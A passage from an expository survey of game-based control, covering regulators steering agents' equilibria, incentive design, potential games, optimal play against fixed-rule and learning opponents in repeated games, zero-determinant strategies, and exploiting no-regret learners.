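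A regulator may also want to make the agents better off. In the one-dimensional example with T = 1 and x(0) = 3, each agent pushes by −1 and has a cost of 1. If they cooperated, each would push by −1.2 and have a cost of 0.9. Yu and Zhang prove that a regulator can always make the equilibrium coincide with the cooperative optimum if its input could control the system when the agents are passive. Here it can push by −3, which brings the state to zero, so the agents don't need to push. This makes the result less impressive, since the regulator does all the work and nobody's cost includes it. Yu and Zhang study control and improvement together in *Controllability and Pareto improvability on Nash equilibriums in game-based control systems* (2025).

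### Whether this is a Stackelberg game

Zhang and colleagues hold that their system differs from a Stackelberg game in the same way that control theory differs from optimisation. The two look similar because the regulator moves first and the agents best-respond, like a Stackelberg leader with several followers. But Yu and Zhang explain that the regulator may pursue something other than a payoff, such as controllability, and that it controls the agents' game without taking part in it.

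This is a fair description of the questions. "Can the office manager reach every temperature?" has an answer even if the manager has no preferences. But the order of moves and the agents' responses are the same as in a Stackelberg game. Once the regulator has to choose among policies, the old problems return. Suppose cooling uses energy, and the manager minimises x² + u².

| What the manager does | Input (u) | Temperature (x) | Manager's cost |
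|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the heaters as fixed and recalculates until nothing changes | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Commits to the best fixed input | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Announces −0.30, then reconsiders once the heaters are set | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Announces the rule u = −x | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row shows why the manager would be tempted to break a promise, a temptation that was absent when cooling was free. In the fourth row, people heat less because they know the manager will offset part of whatever they add. A fixed input of −0.50 would have brought the temperature down only to 0.83. If people set their heaters first, the manager does not have to commit to this rule, because u = −x is then the manager's best response. It can therefore matter more whether the regulator announces a path of inputs, as in Yu and Zhang's model, or a feedback rule, as in Sun and colleagues'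 model, than whether the regulator moves first.

The methods overlap too. Sun and colleagues find a stabilising rule by giving the regulator an artificial cost and solving the resulting Stackelberg game. One of these colleagues is Renren Zhang, who helped to draw the original distinction. Other researchers ask the same kind of question under the older name, as in *Stackelberg-Nash Controllability for Abstract Stochastic Evolution Equations and Applications* (2025).

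The idea of controlling a game's equilibrium also predates 2019. *An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design* (2010) treated a game as a feedback system with prices as the input and examined whether prices could bring the players to a target. *Controllability of stochastic game-based control systems* cites the 1981 paper on incentive controllability by Ho and colleagues, in which the leader can also respond to what each follower does. With that ability, the manager of the office with free heating could regain control by announcing u = −1 − v1. This would cancel whatever person 1 adds, and person 2 would then choose v2 = 1, so x would be zero.

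### What the agents and the regulator must know

The regulator's calculations assume that the agents reach equilibrium. Suppose everyone in the office switches each day to the best response to yesterday's settings. This converges with two people but not with four. If all four want x = 0 and start by heating by 1 each, the temperature goes from 4 to −6 to 9, with swings that grow by half every day. The only equilibrium is for all of them to leave their heaters off, and they never reach it this way. They would reach it if each person moved only halfway to the best response.

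The 2010 paper on game design therefore models players who adjust gradually, and includes their adjustment in the system that prices must control. Mu and Guo (2012) considered plants outside equilibrium from the start in *Towards a Theory of Game-Based Non-Equilibrium Control Systems*, and *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies controllability for players who learn. Agents may also hedge against one another, as in the strategically robust equilibrium of Velasevic and colleagues. A regulator that expects ordinary Nash play would then misjudge their response.

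Equilibrium should also be unique, or the regulator cannot predict what its input will do. For the linear model, Yu and Zhang give a test: a certain determinant must not be zero. In the one-dimensional example, if agent i weights the square of the final state by qi, the determinant is

1 + T·(q1 + q2)

The determinant is always positive if both agents want the state near zero. If both want it far from zero, with q1 = q2 = −½ and T = 1, the determinant is zero, even though each agent has a best plan for any given behaviour of the other. There are then infinitely many equilibria if x(0) + U is zero, and none otherwise.

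The 2025 paper on Stackelberg-Nash controllability guarantees a unique equilibrium only if the followers' payoffs penalize effort heavily enough. When there are several equilibria, a regulator can try to influence which one the players reach. *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design* describes a 2024 experiment that tested this approach. The experimenters chose how play should behave near one of the equilibria and calculated five feedback gains from that choice. A computer then rewarded or taxed the human players each round according to the strategies they chose.

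Yu and Zhang also assume that the regulator knows every matrix in the model, including the agents' costs. Sometimes it can manage with less. The office manager who kept correcting the input by the latest deviation reached the target without knowing t1 or t2, and the same procedure would work with any number of people, as long as they settle into equilibrium each day. But the manager has to know the direction of the response. In the research example with g = 3, a government that answers every shortfall by spending more will make the shortfall grow.

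Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, go further and let a planner learn the agents' costs. The planner knows the physical system and acts only through payments. At the start of each season, it announces each agent's payment as a straight-line function of the state and that agent's action. The agents then play that season's equilibrium, and the planner gets noisy measurements of what they did.

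The planner then updates its estimates of the agents' costs. The measured actions used as explanatory variables contain noise, which would bias ordinary least squares estimates. The planner therefore subtracts a correction based on the known size of the noise. It sets the next payments as if the estimates were true, adding a small random change that helps it keep learning and shrinks over time.

The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true costs. The average extra cost compared with the social optimum goes to zero, and so does the average surplus or deficit from the payments. The guarantee is weak for large systems, however. With n state variables and the best choice of shrinkage, the bound on the average extra cost after H seasons falls roughly as

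H^(−1/(2n + 1))

Halving the bound takes 8 times as many seasons with one state variable and 2,048 times as many with five, though actual performance may be better than the bound.

The proof also requires the agents to find a unique equilibrium immediately in every season and to treat each season as a separate game, ignoring how their behaviour will affect later payments. The factory manager in the ratchet model did consider that effect, and a firm that expects the planner to learn from its actions has the same reason to hide its costs.

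### Writing the agents' payoffs

An engineer who builds the agents can avoid most of these difficulties. Marden and Shamma (2018), in *Game Theory and Control*, point out that a controller is a decision maker. A fleet of robots or a network of sensors contains many controllers, and the designer can give each one a payoff that leads to good results for the whole system. If the two people in the office were programs, the designer would set t1 = t2 = 0, and the temperature would reach the target without input from the manager.

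Cheng and Liu describe how to do this with potential games. A potential game has a single function P that changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Agents that improve their own payoffs one at a time therefore also improve P. The designer first chooses payoffs that make P equal to the overall objective, then chooses a rule by which the agents update their actions until they reach an equilibrium.

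Having a potential is not enough if it is the wrong one. The original office game has one:

P = x² + v1² + v2² − 2·t1·v1 − 2·t2·v2

The two people behave as if they were jointly minimising this function, which is not what the manager wants.

Road traffic is a simple example of how to choose the payoffs. Suppose three drivers each take one of two roads. The first takes n minutes if n drivers use it, and the second always takes 2.5 minutes. If each driver minimizes their own travel time, two will take the first road, and the three drivers' times will total 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 minutes. The lowest possible total is 1 + 5 = 6 minutes, with only one driver on the first road.

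The total time on the first road is n², so the nth car adds 2n − 1 minutes. If each driver on that road counts 2n − 1 minutes as its own travel time, the potential equals the total time. For a second car, joining the first road would then count as 3 minutes and staying away as 2.5, so it stays away. The designer of driverless cars could write this rule into the software. A road authority would have to charge human drivers a toll worth n − 1 minutes, and it would need to know how much each driver values a minute.

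Suitable costs cannot always be found, and it may not be obvious whether a game has a potential. In a small game, one can follow a closed loop of moves, with one player moving at a time, and add up what each player gains from its own moves. The sum must be zero if the game has a potential. In the two-by-two game used to introduce commitment, the sum is 2, so that game has no potential. For larger finite games, Cheng and Liu describe a system of linear equations that has a solution exactly when a potential exists.

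The agents may also stop at a local optimum. Suppose two robots have to meet at one of two places. Meeting at the first has a cost of 1, meeting at the second a cost of 0, and going to different places a cost of 2. If both are at the first place, neither will leave alone, because that would raise the cost to 2. Cheng and Liu note that reaching the global optimum generally requires more powerful algorithms, usually ones in which agents choose some moves at random.

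When agents already have their own payoffs, the designer can only add payments to those payoffs. In *Pareto-Improving Incentive Mechanism for Noncooperative Dynamical Systems Under Sustainable Budget Constraint*, Yan and Hayakawa (2024) design such payments for agents that gradually move in whatever direction improves their own payoffs. The payments are meant to raise a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs without making any agent worse off along the way, and the regulator must be able to sustain them from its budget.

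## Plants that follow a fixed rule in a repeated game

A firm may install a trading program to make money and then never change its rule, even when the rule loses money. If the rule depends only on a fixed number of past rounds, the program is a finite-state system, and playing well against it is an optimal control problem.

Mu and Guo studied this case in their 2012 paper on plants outside equilibrium. A human, the controller, plays an infinitely repeated two-by-two game against a machine and aims for the highest average payoff. The machine picks each move by a fixed rule based on both players' moves in the last k rounds.

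### The best cycle

One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side either cooperates or defects. The table lists the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in a computer tournament, with the human's payoff first.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Human cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Human defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both defect and each get 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Axelrod's matches lasted 200 rounds, and the program tit for tat won, as *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* recounts. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

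Suppose the machine plays tit for tat. The state is the pair of moves in the last round, so there are four states. Each state fixes the machine's next move, and the human's choice determines the next state. The states form a graph with four points and two arrows leaving each point. A machine that remembers k rounds has 4^k states, which is 16 for two rounds and more than a million for ten.

The graph for tit for tat has six cycles that visit no state twice.

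| Human's repeating pattern | Payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect, cooperate | 3, 5, 0 | 2.67 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate | 3, 5, 1, 0 | 2.25 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 5, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

Steady cooperation gives the best long-run average payoff. Any long run of play breaks up into cycles plus a few leftover rounds, so its average cannot stay above that of the best cycle. Mu and Guo prove that play under the optimal strategy becomes periodic after finitely many rounds.

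According to *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (2010), a human playing against any finite machine can get the average payoff of the best simple cycle reachable from the machine's initial state. The human's moves can make some cycles unreachable. One such machine starts by cooperating, and afterwards cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the last round. A human who defects against it once gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in every later round. No later input brings back mutual cooperation, so the system is not controllable.

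Cheng considers a human who discounts future payoffs and plays against tit for tat. The human does best by always cooperating if the discount factor is at least two thirds, by alternating between defection and cooperation if it is between one quarter and two thirds, and by always defecting if it is below one quarter.

If the machine's rule involves chance, each choice can lead to several states with known probabilities. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) treats this as a Markov decision process, the standard model for control under chance, with the last k rounds as its state. In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Zhu and Lin (2025) prove that even a human with unlimited memory gains nothing by looking back further than the machine does. Sometimes the human needs less memory than the machine. For example, the best reply to tit for tat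 is to cooperate every round, which requires no memory. *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports conditions under which a player can safely remember fewer rounds than its opponent.

*The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) and *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) show that cycles also occur in play against some programs that learn.

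### Why the best player may lose

Mu and Guo also asked whether a human who maximises their own payoff earns at least as much as the machine. In the prisoner's dilemma, the human does if the machine remembers one round, but may earn less than the machine if it remembers two or more.

With one round of memory and the payoffs above, the human could finish behind the machine only if their best cycle included the state in which only the human cooperates, but not the one in which only the human defects. If the machine never cooperates in that cycle, the human averages at most 0.5 and would do better by always defecting, which yields at least 1 per round.

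If the machine does cooperate at some point, the average is still at most 1.5. But the human could defect in that round and earn 5. If the machine cooperates again, the human can earn another 5. If it defects, the human can return to the state before the defection after one bad round. Either way, the human averages at least 2.5, so the losing cycle was not the best one.

Suppose the machine remembers the last two rounds and cooperates only if, in both of them, the human cooperated while the machine defected. The human must then cooperate through two defections for each round in which the machine cooperates.

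| Human's repeating pattern | Human's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 4.33 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The human earns the most from the last pattern, although the machine earns twice as much. A human who cared only about not losing to the machine would always defect and earn 1.

Maximising one's own payoff can differ from beating the opponent when the total payoff is not fixed. In a game of pure conflict, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the two aims agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs add up to anything from 2 to 6, and the human may have to raise the machine's payoff a lot to raise their own a little. Tit for tat defects only after its opponent has defected, so it never finishes a match ahead, yet it won Axelrod's tournament on total points.

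### Finding out the rule

Mu and Guo also consider the case where the human does not know the machine's rule and has to identify it. A deterministic rule is a table of 4^k replies, one for each state, and the human learns one reply with each new state visited. The human therefore has to leave the best cycle found so far to learn more, as in dual control, but may be unable to undo a wrong move.

If both sides have cooperated in every round so far, the human cannot tell from the machine's behaviour whether it is playing tit for tat, is an unconditional cooperator, or is the unforgiving machine that never cooperates again after a defection. The human can find out by defecting once and then cooperating.

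The test loses the human 1 point, once, against tit for tat, because they earn 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Against an unconditional cooperator, the human learns that they can earn 5 per round instead of 3. Against the unforgiving machine, the human's payoff falls permanently from 3 per round to 1. A human who cares only about the long-run average should run the test if the machine is more likely to be an unconditional cooperator than unforgiving, and otherwise should not run it.

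Finding the best reply gets much harder when there are more candidate rules. Zhu and Lin show that when a human plays an opponent drawn at random from a list of known rules, each with limited memory, the best reply may need more than any fixed length of memory, because an early round may be the only clue to which rule the human faces. The best reply is also computationally hard to find. An outside observer can infer such rules from records of play, as Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004) do in *The Ghost in the Machine*, using people's choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

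### A leader that chooses the rule

The machine with two rounds of memory earns 3.33, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, so someone who could choose the machine's rule would have reason to choose that one. Mu and Guo (2010), in *How cooperation arises from rational players?*, study this choice as a kind of Stackelberg game in which the leader's rule may depend only on the last round. They prove that the leader ends up playing tit for tat and the follower always cooperates, so both earn 3.

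Their result on one round of memory explains why. The follower is the optimiser, so it never earns less than the leader. The two payoffs add up to at most 6, so the leader can earn at most 3, which it does by playing tit for tat.

The leader and follower roles matter because these two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. If the follower kept cooperating whatever the leader did, the leader would gain by defecting every round, earning 5 per round. The leader keeps to its rule because the follower will optimise again after any change, and the follower's best reply to constant defection is to defect, which leaves the leader with 1 per round.

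The leader must therefore revise its rule more slowly than the follower revises its reply, so that the follower has settled before the leader compares rules. A leader that judged a new rule by its first few rounds would receive payoffs of 5 and conclude that defecting raises its payoff.

In 2013 they stated the condition for cooperation more generally. Play reaches mutual cooperation and stays there if and only if the leader is not allowed to use what they call dominating strategies. The two-round machine suggests why they need this restriction, because it would give the leader 3.33 and the follower 1.67. Cooperation in their model comes both from having a leader and from limiting what the leader can commit to.

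### Fixing payoffs without knowing the rule

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson published a way to control payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing anything about the plant's rule. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hao, Li and Zhou, 2018) derives this method by counting how often the controller cooperates.

The controller now follows a fixed probabilistic rule, and the plant may use any strategy. The columns below give the state after a round, the probability that the controller cooperates in the next round, and the long-run share of rounds that end in that state.

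| Last round | Probability that the controller cooperates | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | p1 | v1 |
| Only the controller cooperated | p2 | v2 |
| Only the controller defected | p3 | v3 |
| Both defected | p4 | v4 |

The controller cooperates in a share v1 + v2 of all rounds. Each of its moves is also a response to the round before, so this share must equal p1·v1 + p2·v2 + p3·v3 + p4·v4. Subtracting one from the other gives

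(p1 − 1)·v1 + (p2 − 1)·v2 + p3·v3 + p4·v4 = 0

The plant's rule does not appear in this equation, which holds however the plant chooses its moves. The plant can therefore change the shares only in ways that satisfy the equation, even if it has a longer memory.

Now suppose the controller wants the plant to average exactly 2. The plant's average payoff is 3·v1 + 5·v2 + 0·v3 + 1·v4. The shares add up to one, so the amount by which this payoff exceeds 2 is

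1·v1 + 3·v2 − 2·v3 − 1·v4

If the controller sets p1 = 2/3, p2 = 0, p3 = 2/3 and p4 = 1/3, each of the four coefficients in its equation equals −1/3 times the difference between the plant's payoff in that outcome and 2. The sum in the equation is then −1/3 times the difference between the plant's average payoff and 2. Since this sum must be zero, the plant's average payoff is 2.

A plant earns an average payoff of 2 whether it always cooperates or always defects. If it always cooperates, the controller cooperates two thirds of the time, and the plant averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. If it always defects, the controller cooperates a quarter of the time, and the plant averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2.

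The same method works for other straight-line relations between the two payoffs. The controller writes the relation as a weighted sum of the payoffs plus a constant, then matches its four coefficients to that sum. Press and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies because a determinant in their proof is zero. Many relations can't be enforced this way because they would require at least one of the four probabilities to be below 0 or above 1.

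Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, write the general relation as

controller's payoff − O = χ·(plant's payoff − O)

where O is a baseline and χ sets how unequal the two sides are. An equaliser, like the rule above, fixes the plant's payoff. A complier sets the baseline at the payoff from mutual cooperation, here 3, and never earns more than the plant. An extortioner sets it at the payoff from mutual defection, here 1, and takes χ times as much of the gains above that level.

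With χ = 3, one such extortionate controller cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The plant can raise its own payoff only by raising the controller's by three times as much. The plant does best by cooperating every round, which gives it 1.91 and the controller 3.73.

An optimising plant therefore loses to a controller that remembers one round. This is consistent with Mu and Guo's result, which concerns machines that never randomise. But it means their leader would have chosen extortion over tit for tat if it could have randomised.

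### What the controller cannot force

A zero-determinant strategy lets the controller fix a relation between the two players' payoffs, but the plant still chooses its own moves. If the plant always defects, the controller gets at most 1 per round, so no strategy can guarantee the controller more than that.

An equaliser can fix the plant's payoff only between 1 and 3, because the plant gets at least 1 if it always defects and at most 3 if it always cooperates.

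Even a successful equaliser may be useless for steering the plant. The plant gets 2 whatever it does, so it has no reason to do what the controller wants. The controller gets 3.67 if the plant always cooperates and 0.75 if it always defects.

Extortion gives the plant only a weak reason to cooperate. By refusing, the plant forgoes 0.91 and lowers the extortioner's payoff by 2.73. Experimenters have tested whether people accept such terms, and a plant that cares about fairness may well refuse them.

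Hao and colleagues ask for less than an exact relation. They replace the equation with inequalities, which many more rules satisfy. For a controller with p2 = 0, the plant gets at most 2 if

- p1 is at most 2/3,
- p3 is at most 2/3, and
- p4 is at most 1/3.

The plant gets at least 2 if each of the three is at least 2. Only the equaliser meets both sets of conditions. Tit for tat has p1 = 1, p2 = 0, p3 = 1 and p4 = 0, and by the same method it keeps the plant's payoff between 1 and 3.

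A controller can impose several such limits at once and find a suitable rule by linear programming. Hao and colleagues simulated 5,000 random plant strategies against each of three rules, in a version of the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. One rule kept the plant's payoff between 0 and 2, another kept it between 0.5 and 1.5, and an equaliser held it at exactly 1.

Of these rules, the most useful for steering the plant are those that enforce cooperation. Under such a rule, the controller always cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation. It also keeps the plant's payoff at or below a line through the point where both get 3, so the plant can get 3 only if the controller does too. The plant's only best reply is full cooperation.

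The target region must include an outcome that can arise when the plant always defects and another that can arise when it always cooperates, because the controller cannot prevent the plant from doing either. Even a rule that enforces cooperation works only on a plant that pursues a higher payoff and finds its best reply.

### Steering a player that adapts

The extortioner may be the player that adapts, trying different values of χ and keeping the one that gives it the highest payoff. Chen and Fu look for fixed strategies, which they call unbending, that give such a player its highest payoff when it plays fairly.

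They use a donation game, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. In one of their examples, the unbending player always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after it alone defected. It cooperates with probability 2/3 after it alone cooperated, and with probability 1/4 after mutual defection.

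| Extortioner's demand (χ) | Extortioner's payoff | Unbending player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 2 | Approaching 2 |

The extortioner gets the ratio it demands in every row, but it cannot fix the size of the payoffs. Greater demands lead to more rounds of defection, so both sides earn less. An extortioner that adjusts χ to raise its own payoff therefore lowers it toward 1 and ends up behaving like tit for tat.

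The unbending player gives up some payoff while it waits for the other side to adapt. At χ = 3 it earns 0.45, and it could earn more by giving in and always cooperating. As with Mu and Guo's leader, its influence depends on keeping to its rule throughout the wait.

Chen and Fu extend the result to players whose probability of cooperating depends only on their opponent's last move. Against the family of unbending strategies that includes the example, the best such player always cooperates after its opponent cooperates if b/c is at least the golden ratio, about 1.62. For smaller ratios, always defecting may be better.

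However, a player that improves in small steps may never find the best strategy. Against the unbending player in the example, a player that always defects earns 1.29. If it instead cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates, and never after a defection, its payoff falls until p reaches 0.2 and then rises, eventually to 2. A player that starts with p below 0.2 and follows the slope of its payoff will return to always defecting.

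The unbending player can remove this dip by forgiving less. If it cooperates after mutual defection with probability 1/6 or less, the other player never lowers its own payoff by cooperating more.

### Feedback on a running total

The controller can also enforce a relation by basing its actions on a running total. Ueda (2026), in *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games*, starts from a quantity the controller wants to keep near zero on average, such as the difference between the two payoffs. The controller sums this quantity over all past rounds. If the total is zero or negative, it takes the action with the best worst case for raising the total. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best worst case for lowering it.

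In Axelrod's game, the controller defects when it is level or behind in total payoff and cooperates when it is ahead. Defecting changes its lead by 0 or +5, and cooperating changes it by 0 or −5. If the controller starts level, its lead is therefore always 0 or 5. After 1,000 rounds, the two players' average payoffs differ by at most 0.005.

This works like a thermostat, and the controller needs no model of the plant. But as with extortion, it does not determine how much the two sides earn. Each side gets 1 if the plant always defects and, after the first round, 3 if the plant always cooperates.

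Ueda mainly asks whether such feedback still works in a stochastic game, where the payoffs depend on a state that the players' moves can change. Feedback on the payoff difference still works in one of his examples, where mutual cooperation leads to a good state and any defection leads to a bad one.

The general test again concerns cycles. Feedback works if and only if two conditions hold:

- While the controller is trying to raise the total, no cycle that the plant can produce lowers it.
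- While the controller is trying to lower the total, no cycle that the plant can produce raises it.

Suppose the game alternates between two seasons. In one, the controller can guarantee a gain of at least 5 on the plant. In the other, it cannot keep its worst-case loss below 8. The plant can then put the controller 3 further behind in every pair of rounds, and no feedback rule of this kind can prevent that.

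Ueda divides a prisoner's dilemma with two alternating states into twelve cases according to its payoffs. Zero-determinant strategies that use only the previous round can equalise the payoffs in four of these cases. Feedback on the total can do so in eight, and in the other four only at borderline values.

The controller can achieve more because it remembers the total, which reflects every past round. *Autocratic Strategies of Multi-State Games* (2020) also finds that one round of memory can be too little when the state changes. If the controller passes through several states in which it has only one action, it may have to remember what happened in them and respond once it has a choice again.

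Ueda's proof covers only games in which the moves alone determine the next state. Checking the condition can also be hard, because the number of cycles may grow exponentially with the number of states.

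## Plants that learn from payoffs

Unlike a plant with a fixed rule, a learning plant chooses an action more often if that action has produced high payoffs so far. The theory of learning in games mostly covers the case where every player learns this way. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) summarises the classic results. In zero-sum games, average play over time approaches a Nash equilibrium. In other games, it approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play that no player could improve on by switching to one fixed action throughout.

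In the two-by-two game used to introduce commitment, Up earns the controller 1 more than Down whatever the plant does. If both sides learn, the controller drifts towards Up and the plant towards Left, and the controller ends up with a payoff of 1.

The classic results do not cover a controller that knows how the plant learns and uses that knowledge to plan. Such a controller can get a payoff of about 2.5 from the same game.

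### Three learning rules

The best-known rules keep a score for each of the plant's actions. The score is what the action would have earned against all of the controller's moves so far:

S(b) = sum over past rounds of the plant's payoff from b against the controller's actual move

In the two-by-two game, the plant gets 1 for playing Left against Up or Right against Down, and 0 otherwise. Left's score is therefore the number of times the controller has played Up, and Right's score is the number of times it has played Down.

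Under fictitious play, the plant picks the action with the highest score. This is its best response if it believes the controller draws each move at random, with the same frequencies as in the past.

Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, picks each action with a probability that rises with its score:

probability of b = exp(η·S(b)) / sum over all actions c of exp(η·S(c))

The learning rate η sets how strongly the plant reacts. Follow-the-regularised-leader, or FTRL, is the general family. The plant chooses the probabilities x that maximise

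η·[sum over b of x(b)·S(b)] − h(x)

where h is a penalty, called the regulariser, that keeps the plant from putting everything on one action too soon. If h is the sum of x(b)·log x(b), the result is Hedge. Another common choice is half the sum of the squared probabilities.

The table shows how often the plant goes Right under each rule, given how far Right's score is ahead of Left's.

| Lead of Right over Left | Fictitious play | Hedge, η = 0.1 | FTRL with squares, η = 0.1 |
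|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 52% | 55% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Suppose the plant uses fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and goes Left when the scores are tied. The controller plays Down 500 times and then Up 500 times. The plant goes Left in the first round and Right in the next 499, so the controller gets 2 in each of those 499 rounds. When the controller switches to Up, Right is 500 points ahead. Each Up reduces the lead by 1, so the plant goes Right in all 500 of these rounds and the controller gets 3 in each. Over the 1,000 rounds, the controller averages 2.498.

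Against Hedge with η = 0.1, the same plan averages about 2.47, because the plant still goes Left fairly often when the lead is small.

### Regret

Researchers judge learning rules by their regret, which is how much more the plant would have earned with the best single action in hindsight:

regret = (highest score of any action) − (what the plant actually earned)

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round tends to zero whatever the other side does.

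The plant in the example went Right 999 times and earned 499. Either always going Left or always going Right would have earned 500, so its regret is only 1, even though it earned nothing in the last 500 rounds. Regret is calculated with the controller's moves held fixed, so it does not account for the controller choosing those moves because of how the plant learns.

The controller has large regret by the same measure. Against a plant that went Right 999 times, always playing Up would have earned the controller almost 3 per round. But the plant would have gone Left if the controller had always played Up, so a controller that tried to keep its own regret low would go back to earning 1 per round.

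Fictitious play does not always keep regret low. If the controller alternates between Down and Up, the plant plays Left against Down and Right against Up. It earns nothing in 1,000 rounds, although playing either action every round would have earned 500. Hedge avoids this by changing its probabilities gradually. Up to constant factors, its regret over T rounds is at most 1/η + η·T. If the designer sets η in proportion to 1/√T, regret grows no faster than √T, so regret per round goes to zero.

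### When the controller gets its Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that, in a long enough game against any no-regret learner, a controller can bring its average payoff per round as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value. The controller must know the learner's payoffs but not which learning rule it uses. The learner must also have no weakly dominated action, which is an action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

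In the proof, the controller shifts its commitment slightly past the point where the plant is indifferent, as the leader does in Bulinski and colleagues' paper. Suppose the controller plays Down with probability q in every round. Going Left then reduces the plant's payoff by 2q − 1 on average. If the plant's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it can go Left at most 1,000/(2q − 1) times, and each time reduces the controller's payoff by 2.

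| Probability of Down (q) | Controller's payoff if the plant always goes Right | Largest possible share of rounds with Left | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 5% | 2.39 |
| 0.53 | 2.47 | 1.7% | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.5% | 2.39 |

If the controller commits to odds very close to even, the plant has too little incentive to learn the right reply. As the game gets longer, the controller can commit to odds closer to even, and the guarantee approaches 2.5.

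### When it can get more

The controller can sometimes beat its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. Deng and colleagues show this with a game where the learner has three actions. The version below uses 0.01 in place of a small number that they adjust to the learner. The controller's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

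The controller would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the controller loses 2. If it commits to Bottom exactly half the time, the learner is willing to play Right, and the controller averages 0, which is its Stackelberg value.

Suppose the controller instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against fictitious play. The learner plays Left in the first half, and Middle's score falls to −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left's score drops below zero within a few rounds, and the learner turns to Right. Middle's score rises by one point per round, so it takes all 500 rounds to catch up. Meanwhile, the controller gets 2 per round, averaging about 0.99 over the whole game.

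The learner's total payoff is −1, and no fixed action would have earned more than 0, so its regret is again only 1. But in each of the 494 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it a point. Swap regret, a stricter measure, counts this loss. It is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it used that action, which here is almost 500.

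Deng and colleagues prove that in the long run the controller cannot average more than its Stackelberg value if any of three conditions holds:

- The learner's average swap regret goes to zero.
- The learner has only two actions and its average regret goes to zero.
- The game is one of pure conflict and the learner's average regret goes to zero.

With two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, so no plan against Hedge in the two-by-two game can average much more than 2.5. A designer worried about exploitation can therefore choose a no-swap-regret rule, and a standard method converts an ordinary no-regret rule into one.

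The trick in the three-action game works against a broad class of learning rules called mean-based, which includes Hedge and several other popular rules. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose score is far behind another's.

Against such a learner, the controller faces an optimal control problem. The state is the learner's scores, which change with the controller's moves. Each of the learner's actions has a region of the state space where its score is highest. In the example, the path starts where all scores are equal, spends the first half in Left's region, crosses into Right's region, and stops just as it reaches Middle's. Within a region, the controller can replace its sequence of moves with a single steady mix that earns the same and ends at the same point, so only the crossings between regions matter. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan either needs no more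 steps than the learner has actions or repeats a cycle of at most that many steps. In 2019 they did not know how to compute the best plan in general.

### Small gains in games of pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, the controller can exceed its Nash payoff by at most the learner's regret. In a long game this gain is negligible per round, but the total can still grow.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use the example of a penalty kick. The kicker scores if he and the goalkeeper choose different sides, so a kicker who picks sides at random scores half the time. Suppose the goalkeeper uses Hedge with η = 0.1 and the kicker alternates between left and right. After each kick to the left, the goalkeeper dives left with probability 0.525, and the kicker shoots right. The goalkeeper has then seen equally many kicks to each side, so he dives left with probability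 0.5 on the next kick, which goes left. The kicker scores about 512 times in 1,000 kicks instead of 500.

The kicker gains about η·T/8 extra goals. If the contest were 100 times longer and the goalkeeper reduced η to a tenth of its value, the kicker would gain about 125 extra goals instead of 12, but the gain per kick would be a tenth as large.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that noise in the goalkeeper's scores, such as unreliable scouting reports, does not in general remove the kicker's gain, even though the kicker never sees the noise and so cannot tell exactly what the goalkeeper believes. With the usual declining learning rate and noise that averages to zero, they obtain gains that grow like √T, under some conditions on the game and the noise.

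### The best plan against Hedge

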